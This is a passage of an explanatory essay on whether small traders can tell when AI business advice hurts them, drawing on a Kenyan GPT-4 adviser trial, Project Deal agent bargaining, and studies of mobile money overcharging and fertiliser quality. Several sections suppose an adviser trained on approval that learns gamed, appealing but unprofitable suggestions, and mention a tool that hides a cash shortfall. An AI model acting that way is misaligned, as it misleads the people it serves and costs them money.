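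All five are sensible, and they were numbered only so the seller could reply, not to rank them. The seller chose flexible prices and got five more ideas: selling in smaller measures, bulk discounts such as a free litre with every ten, a loyalty scheme, credit for trusted regulars, and promotions such as "buy one get one free".

The adviser never asked what the milk cost or what it sold for, and the ranking depends heavily on both. Suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. These are invented prices. The five ideas then look very different:

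- Quarter-litres at 15 shillings keep the whole margin, apart from the cost of packaging.
- Ten litres normally earn 100 shillings. Giving away an eleventh costs 50, so the discount halves the profit on the sale.
- If the loyalty scheme gives the same reward, a free litre after ten, it costs the same, even when the customer would have kept coming anyway.
- A customer who takes ten litres on credit and never pays costs the seller 500 shillings, the profit on 50 litres.
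- With "buy one get one free", the seller pays 100 shillings for two litres and receives 60, losing 40 on every pair.

An experienced trader could do these sums quickly, but the list contained no prices to prompt them, and it presented all five ideas in the same helpful tone.

The seller next asked what to sell alongside milk. The adviser proposed tea and coffee, cereals, bread, sweeteners or other dairy products, and the seller chose dairy. Dairy is appealing because its supply chain is similar to milk's, as the adviser pointed out, but it also needs cold storage, which the adviser mentioned only after the seller had chosen. Sugar and tea leaves keep for months without a fridge, so the seller would lose much less money on them in a slow week. Whether dairy was still the better choice depended on the fridge, the neighbours' shops and the customers' tastes, and the chat contained almost no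 information about these.

The yoghurt didn't sell, and the seller later reported having no reliable supplier and customers who didn't like the new products. The adviser's next list included making cheese and selling milk-based desserts. The seller picked desserts, asked for more, and eventually got instructions for surveying customers. The conversation doesn't show whether yoghurt was a bad idea or a good one that needed a better supplier. The seller also couldn't know how bread would have sold.

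The other published conversation is with a high performer, the owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, who questioned the advice much more. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that the customers had low or middle incomes. When the adviser recommended collecting feedback, the owner replied that many customers were passengers passing through, so their opinions might not be a good guide. The owner also tried one special meal before asking about changing the whole menu. The contrast fits the published explanation well, but the team chose these two examples from hundreds of users.

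### How far the results apply

Nobody has shown that the adviser was misaligned. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly with RLHF, so the model may have learned to make suggestions sound better than they were, but the trial didn't test this. The results show that ordinary AI advice can probably hurt the people it is supposed to help, but not how often models give advice that sounds better than it is, or how much damage that advice does.

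The model is also more than three years old. A current one might request the milk seller's prices and do the sums, which would remove some of the worst options, but its suggestions might also be more persuasive. It would still lack facts that only the owner knows, so some of the difficulty of choosing would remain.

The owners were not typical stallholders. Their median age was 26, 53% had finished college, and only 10% had never started it. They may have been better at judging written advice than most market traders, or less experienced in business. The sources contradict each other on how familiar the owners were with AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the appendix reports that 36% were already using ChatGPT at least once a week. The appendix is the better source because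 it gives the survey data.

Two and a half months is a short time to judge business advice. A new product can lose money at first and become profitable later, while a discount can do the reverse. The owners also reported their own sales and profits. Because they lived all over Kenya, few would have been competing with one another. If every stall in one market had the same adviser and cut its prices, the discounts would bring each stall few new customers.

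This is one trial, and its main finding comes from comparing two halves of the sample. The team planned the comparison in advance, which makes it much more credible than a pattern found afterwards. They also planned comparisons by gender and by previous ChatGPT use, and neither showed a clear difference. The harm to low performers is probably real, but it could easily be smaller in another trial, and the 15% gain for high performers could disappear.

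David Holtz, one of the researchers, is more optimistic. He told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help most people. The adviser cost only a few dollars per person, so even a small average gain would make it worthwhile. But the researchers tested only one version, so nobody knows which tweaks would work.

### If some of the suggestions were gamed

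The trial's adviser didn't learn from its users. Otis and colleagues point out that, in theory, a developer could use data like theirs to improve the recommendations. The results would depend heavily on which data the developer used. The quickest signal is the number an owner types to hear more about a suggestion, which arrives within minutes and costs nothing to collect. Profits arrive weeks later, if at all, and depend on many things besides the advice.

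A developer who trained on those numbers would reward suggestions for sounding interesting. The suggestion of "other dairy products" would count as a success because the milk seller asked to hear more, even though the yoghurt failed. Over many conversations, the adviser would learn which ideas struggling owners like to hear about, whether or not those ideas raise profits. Such suggestions would be gamed outputs, like the invented transport expense.

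The adviser would have to game only a few of its suggestions. Suppose it games one of five, and an owner follows one of the five. If all five are equally attractive, the owner picks the gamed one 20% of the time. If the gamed one is three times as attractive as each of the others, the owner picks it 43% of the time (three times out of seven). An expert who graded all five suggestions would find 80% of them sound, but that figure would be misleading because owners don't choose suggestions at random.

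High performers might lose their advantage too. They seem to have done well by favouring ideas that suited their businesses, and an AI model can easily make advice look like a good fit. The adviser's first reply to the fast-food owner mentioned the joint and the terminus, then gave a list that would suit almost any café: a distinctive menu, good service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. Training for approval could make this kind of wording more convincing. In the simple model, an owner who went from choosing well three times out of four to only half the time would lose the whole gain of 300 shillings a week.

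This advice is also harder to check than a tax rate or a stock order, because owners can't look up whether a loyalty scheme will work at their stall. They can rule out some ideas with arithmetic, such as the free litre of milk, and try others on a small scale. A general warning doesn't seem to be enough, since the owners in the trial had one and low performers still lost money, though they might have lost more without it.

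### Later trials

Several newer trials are testing AI tools with small firms, but none appears to have published results. In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera and colleagues (2026) plan to measure sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027. They also give owners a comparison with others in their industry, to counter overconfidence. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), a trial led from the Universidad de los Andes in Chile, tests a short online course that introduces generative AI and teaches business practices such as marketing and stock management.

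The trial closest to a repeat of the Kenyan one is in Kampala. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 166 entrepreneurs a customised language model to help them understand their market and attract customers, and are comparing them with 166 others. They will measure business practices and profits. The sample is about half the size of the Kenyan one, so the trial could easily miss a difference between strong and weak businesses.

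The most relevant trial for traders without smartphones is in Tanzania. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) registered it in June as *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*. They randomly assigned 3,000 business owners and aspiring owners to recorded lessons about credit, a voice assistant called AVA, both, or neither. People call a toll-free number and ask AVA questions in Swahili. Viamo, which also runs Nestlé's Maggi Mami, provides the service.

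The team aims to interview about 1,200 of them by phone. The main outcomes are borrowing, knowledge of credit, and confidence in running a business, including whether people feel they have somewhere to turn for advice. The researchers expect AVA to improve confidence and access to advice the most, but an assistant that gave bad advice in a reassuring voice could raise both. The knowledge questions are a better test because they have right answers, such as the typical fee on a merchant loan, which is about 11%. The survey also asks about weekly income, but the researchers call that part exploratory because the study is so short.

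## Noticing from business results that a tool is failing

Struggling owners in the Kenyan trial would have found it very hard to see their loss of almost 10% in their own accounts, because average profits were rising anyway. The researchers found it by comparing them with hundreds of other owners. A stallholder has only the stall's own past results, which vary so much that a 10% fall can go unnoticed for years.

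### How many weeks it takes

Suppose the owner of the example stall starts to follow a tool's advice on stock, and the advice is bad enough to cut average profit from 3,000 shillings a week to 2,700. The owner keeps perfect records and compares average profit before the change with average profit after it. The number of weeks needed in each period is:

*n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² / (drop / standard deviation)²

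The constant 1.645 means that an owner whose tool had done no harm would wrongly blame it 5% of the time. The constant 0.842 gives the owner an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The formula begins with a 2 because chance affects both averages.

Here the drop is 300 shillings and the standard deviation is 1,500, so the ratio is 0.2 and *n* is about 310. The owner needs records for 310 weeks before the change and 310 weeks after it, about twelve years in total.

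| Fall in average profit | Shillings a week | Weeks needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 310 |
| 20% | 600 | 78 |
| 30% | 900 | 35 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 13 |

The formula squares the ratio, so a loss half as large takes four times as long to detect. Even an owner who knew the old average exactly would need about 155 weeks of new results to detect a 10% fall.

In practice, an owner might instead compare average profit in the two months before the change with the two months after. With eight weeks on each side, the chance of detecting the 10% fall is about 11%, not much higher than the 5% chance of a false alarm. About one time in three, average profit would be higher after the change, and the owner would probably credit the tool.

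Dropping a tool after its first bad week doesn't work either, because an owner would drop good tools nearly as fast as bad ones. Profit falls below 1,500 shillings in about one week in six when nothing is wrong, and in about one week in five when the tool is costing the owner 300 shillings a week.

The loss is easier to detect in a narrower figure. Suppose the bad advice concerns only tomatoes, and weekly profit on tomatoes has a standard deviation of 300 shillings. The same loss is now as large as the standard deviation, and thirteen weeks on each side are enough to detect it. But the owner would first have to suspect that tomatoes were the problem, and then keep separate accounts for them.

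### Seasons and runs of bad weeks

The formula underestimates the number of weeks needed because it assumes that each week is independent of the one before. A closed road or a sick child can reduce profit for a month, so bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, and each extra week of records adds less information. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the owner needs about 575 weeks on each side instead of 310. At a correlation of 0.5, the owner needs about 930.

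Seasonal changes can also make a harmful tool look helpful. Suppose the owner starts using the tool in November, just before a holiday season that normally raises weekly profit by 20%, from 3,000 to 3,600 shillings. If the tool reduces profit by a tenth, the owner makes 3,240 shillings a week and sees a rise. Comparing December with last December would remove most of this effect, but it gives the owner only a few comparable weeks each year.

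Few stalls would last long enough for the full test anyway. For *Minding Small Change among Small Firms in Kenya* (2014), Beaman, Magruder and Robinson counted the businesses in several market centres in western Kenya in October 2009, but could trace only half of them when they returned the following March. The firms that joined their study had been running for 5.7 years on average, slightly less than the 310 weeks (about six years) the owner needs before starting to use the tool.

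If profit falls, the owner still has to work out why, because a new stall across the road could cause the same drop as bad advice from the tool.

### How much real profits vary

These results depend on the assumption that the stall's weekly profit has a standard deviation of half its average. Measured profits suggest that this figure is reasonable, or perhaps too low.

*Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) describes business profits as noisy and only weakly correlated over time, compared with outcomes in health and education. *Measuring microenterprise profits* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2009) reports surveys of very small firms in Sri Lanka. From one quarter to the next, monthly profit fell by a third or more at about 25% of the firms and rose by half or more at about another 25%. If these changes follow a bell curve on a proportional scale, and one quarter's profit is independent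 of the last, the standard deviation of a firm's monthly profit is about 44% of its average.

That figure is for monthly profit. Weekly profit should vary more, because good and bad weeks partly cancel out within a month, so the example stall is probably steadier than many real ones. But the Sri Lankan figures also include seasonal changes and mistakes in the owners' recall.

In *Using PDA consistency checks to increase the precision of profits and sales*, Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) tried to find out how much of the variation was error. They surveyed 907 small firms in Accra and Tema, Ghana, and interviewers entered the answers on handheld computers. If an owner's monthly profit had fallen by more than a third or risen by more than half since the last survey, the device prompted the interviewer to ask whether both figures were right. Interviewers asked 287 owners this question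 about changes between the second and third surveys. The owners corrected ten of the earlier figures and nine of the later ones, and said the rest were right.

Owners can confirm a wrong figure, and the team had no official records to check their answers against. But few owners would confuse a month when profit doubled with an ordinary one, so most of the large swings were probably real.

To run the test, an owner also needs the figures. *Measuring Microenterprise Profits* (2007), an earlier version of the Sri Lankan paper, notes that most very small firms keep no financial records, and only 30% of the firms in the study by Beaman and colleagues kept them. Records can also mislead. According to a World Bank summary of research in Sri Lanka, the profits owners stated were larger than their revenues minus their expenses. Much of the gap came from stock the family used at home, and from owners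 buying goods in one period and selling them in another. A bookkeeping tool that subtracts this week's purchases from this week's sales would show a loss whenever the owner stocked up.

Checking the accounts more often wouldn't help an owner notice a failing tool sooner. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie explains that 30 daily profit figures are no more useful for measuring a steady effect than one accurate total for the month. Frequent records help if they replace figures recalled from a bad memory or cover a longer period, but an owner who already has a reliable weekly figure gains nothing by splitting it into days.

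### Comparing many traders in one week

Data from a large group of traders could reveal in a week a fall in profits that one trader would need twelve years to detect. Suppose 620 stalls like the example sign up for the tool, and the provider randomly gives the advice to half of them. With about 310 stalls in each group, one week's profits give the same 80% chance of revealing the 10% fall, provided that profits vary independently from stall to stall. The formula is the same, except that *n* counts stalls instead of weeks.

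Comparing stalls that get the tool's advice with stalls that don't accounts for the holiday season, because both groups trade through it. It also helps show whether the advice caused a difference in results, because only the advice differs between the groups. The comparison can mislead if all the stalls with the advice are in one market and a flood closes that market. It can also mislead if the stalls compete for the same customers, since a discount at one may take sales from the next.

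In practice, 310 traders would usually be too few, because real stalls differ in size as well as in luck. The firms that Beaman and colleagues studied made an average weekly profit of 1,577 shillings, with a standard deviation across firms of 1,367. With those figures, the formula gives about 930 traders in each group. Comparing each trader with their own earlier profits, or following them for several weeks, would reduce this number. A provider with thousands of users could do this kind of pooled monitoring, but a stallholder could not do it alone.

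### The pod size that seaweed farmers didn't track

All of this assumes that the owner is looking at the right figures. People with years of experience can miss something that greatly affects their income, even when they handle the evidence every season.

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces, called pods, and tie them to lines in shallow water. They harvest about five weeks later, so they get many chances a year to learn what works. They had been farming seaweed for 18 years on average.

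The team surveyed 489 farmers in 2007. Almost all could state the distance between their lines, and almost all had an opinion about the best distance between pods. But 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess at the best size.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, the team planted a set range of weights and also tried two distances between pods. The farmers' spacing was already about right, since the distance most of them used worked best on 80% of the plots.

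The typical farmer's income would have been an estimated 7% higher if farmers had stuck to the best of the pod sizes they already used. In the trial with set pod weights, the estimated gain was 38%. These are projections from the trial harvests that assume prices stay the same, and the researchers call them suggestive. Still, the farmers seem to have been losing more by neglecting pod size than the struggling owners in Kenya lost from bad advice.

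Although the farmers had watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, their pod sizes in the next growing cycle had not changed significantly compared with those of farmers outside the trial. The team then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on that farmer's own plot, and discussed it with them. About two months later, their pods were around 7 grams heavier than the comparison group's, from a starting average of 106 grams.

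That increase is only weakly significant, and is not significant in a stricter analysis. The difference between the farmers' response before and after the table is clearer (p = 0.003, or 0.015 in the stricter analysis). A visitor who explains a table is also giving advice, so the table may account for only part of the difference. But at the start, only roughly 10% of these farmers said they would change their methods on the recommendation of a friend, an aid organisation or the government, while about 40% said they would respond to results from other plots.

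Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behaviour with a model in which tracking any detail takes effort. A farmer who thinks pod size probably doesn't matter doesn't track it, so they never see evidence that it does and have no reason to reconsider. The loss from this mistake can be far larger than the effort it saves.

A trader could easily make the same mistake with an AI tool. An owner who follows the tool's stock advice on some days and ignores it on others is running a rough experiment, as the farmers did when they cut pods of different sizes. After six months, the owner's notebook may list every purchase and sale, but if nobody wrote down which orders the tool suggested, the owner can't compare those orders with the rest. An owner who believes that the weather and the customers decide profit has little reason to record which orders came from the tool.

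### Lost sales that shopkeepers never added up

Beaman and colleagues found a loss that shopkeepers knew about but had not added up. Customers in western Kenya often tried to pay for goods worth 20 shillings with a 200-shilling note, and the seller had no change. The team followed 508 small firms in ten market centres between 2009 and 2011. More than 60% had no workers besides the owner, and about a quarter sold fruit and vegetables.

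At the first interview, 54% of the owners had lost at least one sale in the past week because they lacked change. They had also spent an average of two and a quarter hours looking for change while customers waited. The researchers estimated that the lost profit on those sales and the value of the owner's time together came to 5% of profit for the median firm and 8% for the average firm.

The team tried two ways of drawing attention to the problem. They visited each firm about once a week to ask how many sales it had lost because it lacked change, how long the owner had spent looking for change, and how much cash the owner had brought that morning. Firms joined in a random order, so the researchers could compare firms they had been questioning for some time with firms they had just begun to question. They also randomly chose some firms for a visit to go through the owner's own losses.

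The questions alone cut lost sales by about a third, although they gave the owners no new information. The visit about losses cut lost sales by a further 36%. Of the owners interviewed after that visit, 83% said they had been losing more than they expected. None said they had kept little change on hand because the money earned more elsewhere.

Unlike the seaweed farmers, who couldn't state their pod size, these shopkeepers could count their lost sales when somebody asked. Each loss was small and easy to forget, and they hadn't worked out the total. A tool that occasionally suggests a few kilos too many could cost an owner money in the same way.

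The profit results also confirm how hard it is to find a loss of this size in the accounts. Beaman and colleagues had around 4,800 weekly reports, but simple comparisons between groups showed no clear change in profit even though lost sales had fallen sharply. They found a gain only when they compared each firm with itself over time: weekly profit rose by about 8% after the visit about losses. For profit over the previous two hours, plausible effects ranged from 3% to 27%. A shopkeeper with one shop and a notebook could not detect such a change.

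The owners reported most of the figures themselves, and the team followed each firm for only about twelve weeks. Customers who couldn't get change usually bought from another seller, so part of a shop's gain may have come at its neighbours' expense. The owners may also have gone back to their old habits once the visits stopped.

### Bargaining through a weaker agent

If software did the buying and selling, an owner might see only the final price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this kind of trading among its own staff in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded their belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

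The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model. The participants didn't know about this difference. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people handed over the goods for its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

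For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker Haiku agent cost a user around 12% or 13% on a typical deal. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The agents chose which deals to make, so part of Opus's estimated advantage may come from finding better deals.

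People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time (p = 0.345). At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant, so it's quite possible that some participants sensed the difference but the experiment was too small to show it.

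The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and may have been unusually fond of their agents. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The participants traded things like old bikes and ping-pong balls, which have no obvious right price. A trader who has bought onions every week for ten years knows what they cost and would be much harder to fool.

A much smaller gap would matter to a stall, though. If the example stall buys 15,000 shillings of stock a week, an agent that pays 2% too much costs the owner 300 shillings, a tenth of the profit. On onions at 60 shillings a kilo, the difference is 1.20 shillings a kilo, small enough that an experienced buyer might put it down to a bad morning at the wholesale market.

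### Failures that traders notice the same day

Some failures can be noticed without years of records. If a tool reports that it has ordered forty kilos of tomatoes for Saturday and none arrive, the owner knows by opening time. A customer who gets a reminder for a debt she has already paid will probably complain within the hour. Both failures are obvious because they contradict something specific that somebody expected.

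Missing cash is nearly as easy to spot. If miscounting usually puts the evening total off by about 50 shillings either way, a shortfall of 400 is eight times the usual error, so a single evening's count shows that something unusual has happened.

Owners seem to know their cash well. In 2011, Beaman and colleagues asked the owners of 199 firms how much money they had on hand, then paid them a small amount to show it. The reported and counted amounts matched closely. The same owners' profit figures were so noisy that researchers struggled to detect an 8% change.

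A cash count gives a clear warning only if the owner keeps business money separate from personal money. In interviews at the end of the study, only 64% of the owners said they did. For the others, the missing 400 shillings might have paid for dinner. If the tool hides the shortfall, as it did at the vegetable stall, a problem the owner would have found that evening could take years to show up in the profits.

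## Cheating that buyers cannot see: mobile money and farm supplies

When researchers made test transactions in Ghanaian villages, mobile money agents overcharged on more than one in five. A trader withdrawing cash should find a wrong fee easier to catch than a bad stock order, because the mobile money company sets the fee in advance. Fertiliser buyers have a harder problem, since nobody can see how much nitrogen is in a bag. Both markets are useful comparisons for AI tools because researchers have measured what the buyers couldn't see.

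### How an agent overcharges

Mobile money lets people keep and send money by phone without a bank account. More than $2 trillion passed through it in 2025, according to GSMA's *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025* (2026). Customers deposit and withdraw cash at small shops that act as agents for the provider. The agent earns a commission but may not change the fee the provider sets.

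The most detailed evidence on overcharging comes from eastern Ghana, where the economist Francis Annan ran the experiment in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2025). Annan's 2023 version of the paper lists the usual fees at the time as half a cedi on transactions up to 50 cedis, 1% between 50 and 1,000, and 10 cedis above that.

Agents can overcharge most easily on over-the-counter transactions, in which the customer hands over cash and the money goes through someone else's account. Suppose a stallholder wants to send 160 cedis to a supplier this way. The official fee is 1.60 cedis, but the agent asks for 3. The stallholder pays, and the supplier phones to confirm that the money has arrived, but nothing in the transaction reveals the extra 1.40 cedis. Agents write transactions in a notebook but usually leave out the fee, according to *Gender and Financial Misconduct*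 (Annan 2022).

Providers train agents on the fees and give customers little information. When Annan tested both groups, agents knew the official fee about 80% of the time and customers knew it 42% of the time. Offering a reward for right answers raised the agents' score to 95% but did not change the customers' score, so the customers who answered wrongly did not know the fee.

Looking up the fee can also be difficult. When staff at the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) tried to collect prices from the websites of 35 providers in 16 countries, some lists were incomplete and some providers had left old prices online beside the new ones, according to IPA's *The Hidden Costs of Digital Finance*. Still, IPA's *Two Years of Measuring the Real Costs of Digital Financial Services* reports that 80% of providers made their prices readily available in the first year of the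 project, so missing price lists are only part of the explanation. A list on a website is little use to a villager who can't read it. And a customer who does know the fee may have no other agent to go to, as Annan notes in VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025).

### Telling customers and vendors the price

To measure overcharging, Annan's team trained local residents to act as customers. They followed a short script, made real deposits and withdrawals, opened accounts, and recorded the fee on a tablet out of the agent's sight. Before the experiment, agents overcharged on 22% of 663 transactions. When they did, they took an average of 3.3 cedis too much, about 82% of the average official fee.

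Vendors may treat strangers differently from regular customers. Annan replies that 70% of ordinary transactions were between people who were neither relatives nor friends. This partly addresses the concern, but those transactions could include ones with regular customers.

The experiment covered 130 village markets, with one vendor and the nearby households in each. In late 2019 the team visited every market three times. They taught customers the official fees in some markets, gave customers a free phone number for reporting overcharging in others, and did both in a third group. The team then gave the vendors the same information and made sure they knew customers had it. The remaining markets got visits but no information.

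About eight months after the last visits, vendors in the markets without information overcharged on 29% of test transactions. Information of any kind reduced that rate by 21 percentage points, or 72%, though the plausible range is wide, from 4 to 38 points.

| What customers and vendors learned | Change in overcharging (points) | Change in customers who believed they paid the right fee (points) |
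|---|---|---|
| Official fees | −18 | +11 |
| How to report a vendor | −22 | −5 |
| Both | −21 | +13 |

The differences in the middle column are too small to mean anything. Vendors became about as honest when customers had only the phone number, but the last column shows that those customers didn't come to believe they were paying the right fee (the fall of 5 points could easily be chance). They didn't know the fee, so they couldn't notice the improvement or give honest vendors much credit for it.

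Annan's argument that customers had been too suspicious before the experiment rests on two figures that measure different things: 59% of customers believed they had paid too much at some point, while vendors overcharged on 22% of transactions. A customer who makes four transactions, each with a 22% chance of an overcharge, has a 63% chance of at least one. The 59% may also include problems other than overcharging. Annan's 2022 paper, which uses the same census, reports that 58% of households had met at least one of several problems, such as strangers phoning to ask for their account details, but only 19% said a vendor had ever overcharged them.

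The information brought customers' beliefs closer to the facts. In markets without it, customers whose vendor overcharged in the tests were about 20 points less likely than others to believe they were paying too much. In markets with it, they were about 7 points more likely. Even with the information, customers were only slightly better than chance at telling which vendors cheat.

### Better beliefs and reputation

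Annan credits the results to customers' more accurate beliefs and vendors' greater concern for their reputation, but doesn't estimate how much each reduced overcharging. The paper does divide the increase in customers' use of mobile money between two causes. Weekly use rose by about 45% overall. On a scale similar to a logarithm, it rose by 0.40 in markets where few customers had been suspicious and by 0.90 where many had. Annan attributes the 0.40 to lower fees and the other 0.50, or 55% of the 0.90, to correcting needless suspicion. This split assumes that both groups of customers respond equally to a price cut. It also depends on the survey questions about suspicion, which are the weakest part of the data.

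The evidence for reputation is indirect but fairly convincing. Overcharging fell most among vendors who also sold other things, such as groceries, and so had more to lose from an angry customer. Vendors in the same villages whom the team hadn't approached also overcharged less. Estimates of this drop range from 15 points in J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana* to 22 in the 2023 paper.

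The vendors don't seem to have lost money by being more honest. By Annan's rough calculation, a typical vendor in a market without the information handled 800 cedis a day and kept 1.70 cedis per hundred, earning 13.60 cedis. With the information, the vendor handled 1,250 cedis and kept 1.10 per hundred, earning 13.75. Sales of other goods rose too. Annan asked vendors to predict the programme's effect, and they expected customers to use mobile money only 2.7% more, so they may have been overcharging because they underestimated how many sales they lost by it. Managers at the provider mostly predicted no effect, which may be why the company had never run such a programme, although J-PAL puts the cost at only about $4 a person.

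If honesty is profitable, a vendor could display the official fees on a poster. *Competition for Transparency*, by Pizatella-Haswell, Gupta and Annan, sets out a trial in 175 Ghanaian communities to test what gets vendors to do this. In some communities, all vendors can win 200 cedis in a lottery if they display the poster. In others, customers can also enter by sending in photographs of the shop.

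### Who pays too much

Vendors overcharge some customers more than others. For *Gender and Financial Misconduct*, Annan randomly matched male and female test customers with vendors. The main experiment used 20 men and 20 women, and it and a smaller pilot produced 2,107 transactions in total. All the customers used the same script for the same kinds of transaction.

| Vendor | Customer | Chance of an overcharge, compared with a man served by a man (points) |
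|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | +20 |
| Man | Woman | +15 |
| Woman | Man | +13 |

Women were 41% to 55% more likely than similar men to pay too much. In follow-up surveys, vendors described female customers as less informed about money. The women in the experiment had the same training as the men, so the vendors were acting on an assumption. Similarly, some language models gave less accurate answers to users whose biographies suggested little education.

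Female vendors were 10 percentage points more likely to overcharge than male vendors. Annan attributes this to their lower household incomes and greater dependence on the extra money. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment randomised only who served whom, so it can't show that income was the cause.

Annan estimates that overcharging costs the average Ghanaian household 20 cedis a month. The estimate is probably too high because it applies the village rate to all mobile money in the country, including transfers people make on their own phones.

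### New vendors and customer ratings

Competition can also reduce overcharging. In *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2024), Ghana's two largest mobile money providers agreed to let new vendors start up in randomly chosen villages. MTN, the biggest, had stopped accepting new vendors but lifted the ban for the trial. Of 136 villages, a third got one new vendor, a third got three and a third got none. The new vendors were all local shops that already sold goods such as rice.

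Overcharging fell by 50%. Existing vendors in villages with newcomers overcharged 35% less than vendors in villages without them, and the new vendors overcharged 28% less than the existing vendors in the same villages. If vendors with no new competition overcharged on 30% of transactions, existing vendors facing newcomers would overcharge on about 20%, and the newcomers on about 14%. Customers would therefore be overcharged about a third less often if they stayed with an existing vendor, and roughly half as often if they switched to a new one.

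IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition to Improve Services* reports that customer satisfaction rose by 9%. In the VoxDev interview, Annan suggests that the new vendors, who had not been picked for their honesty, behaved better because a customer who felt cheated on a transfer might also stop buying rice from them.

Ratings by customers might achieve something similar at lower cost. IPA's *Can Rating Mobile Financial Services Providers Reduce Overcharging Practices* describes a project in Bangladesh and Uganda in which volunteers recorded agents' fees in a phone app. *Hidden Fees Highlighted by Hidden Researchers* (Chawla, Fujii and colleagues, 2024) reports that the volunteers found overcharging on about 50% of transactions in Uganda and 5% in Bangladesh, close to the 53% and 5% found by professional test customers. These results cover only the measurement, so whether ratings change agents'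 behaviour is still unknown.

Other surveys give much lower figures for Uganda. IPA's *TCI Year 1 Country Brief Bangladesh* (2025) puts overcharging at 19% in Uganda, 7% in Tanzania and 5% in Bangladesh. A year later, IPA found 12% in Uganda and 1% or less in Tanzania and Bangladesh. The difference is probably partly due to which transactions the testers made. Chawla and colleagues found very high rates of overcharging for sending money and opening accounts, for which agents typically earn no formal commission.

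Experts can also be too pessimistic. Before IPA's first round of measurements, they predicted informal fees on 32% of transactions with agents, but IPA found them on 10%.

### Fertiliser and seed

Buyers can use a price list to settle an argument about a fee, but not one about fertiliser, where the question is whether the label on the bag is true.

Farm supplies sold in Uganda were often substandard. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, tested fertiliser and hybrid maize seed bought in local markets. The fertiliser was missing 30% of its nutrient on average, and they estimated that less than half of the seed sold as hybrid was authentic. An earlier brief by the team, *Low quality, low returns, low adoption* (2015), put the average return on the fertiliser and seed they sampled at −12.2%. At that rate, a farmer who spends 1,000 shillings gets about 878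 back. The World Bank's *Vanishing Returns* cites a study in which 30% of herbicide samples contained less than three-quarters of the active ingredient.

A farmer would struggle to discover this from the harvest. Suppose full-strength fertiliser adds 300 kilos of maize to a plot and a weak bag adds 200, while rain and pests cause harvests to vary with a standard deviation of 400 kilos. The 100-kilo difference is a quarter of the standard deviation, so the one-sided test used for the stall's profits would need about 200 harvests with each kind of fertiliser (2 × 2.487² / 0.25²). These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would reduce this to a few seasons.

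Farmers in Tanzania had the opposite problem, because they distrusted fertiliser that was good. For *Misperceived quality* (2021), Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues interviewed fertiliser sellers in an important farming region and tested samples of what they sold. The nutrient content met industry standards, but farmers were willing to pay less because they believed that sellers were adulterating the fertiliser. Buying it takes about 10% of a year's income per person, according to *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality* (2020).

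IITA's *Research finds no basis for farmers' negative perception* reports that the Tanzanian farmers judged the fertiliser's nutrients by its physical appearance. They offered less if it looked poor. This led them to reject good fertiliser, and they would also have accepted a clean-looking bag with a third of its nitrogen missing. A trader who trusts a profit figure because it comes in a neat table is also judging by appearance.

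Competition between sellers didn't solve the problem. Michelson and colleagues found that prices reflected neither nutrient content nor appearance, even in competitive markets. In the Ghanaian villages, a customer could ask two vendors what they charged for the same transfer, but a farmer can't compare the nitrogen in two dealers' fertiliser by looking at the bags.

The Ugandan and Tanzanian findings don't contradict each other, because the teams tested different supplies in different countries. Farmers in either country had no good way to find out which situation they were in.

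### Why buyers may give up on good products too

A simple model with invented prices shows how weak bags can drive good ones off the market. A good bag of fertiliser adds 4,000 shillings to a farmer's harvest and costs the dealer 2,900 to supply. A weak bag adds 2,000 and costs 2,100. Farmers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value:

2,000 + 2,000 × (share of bags they believe are good)

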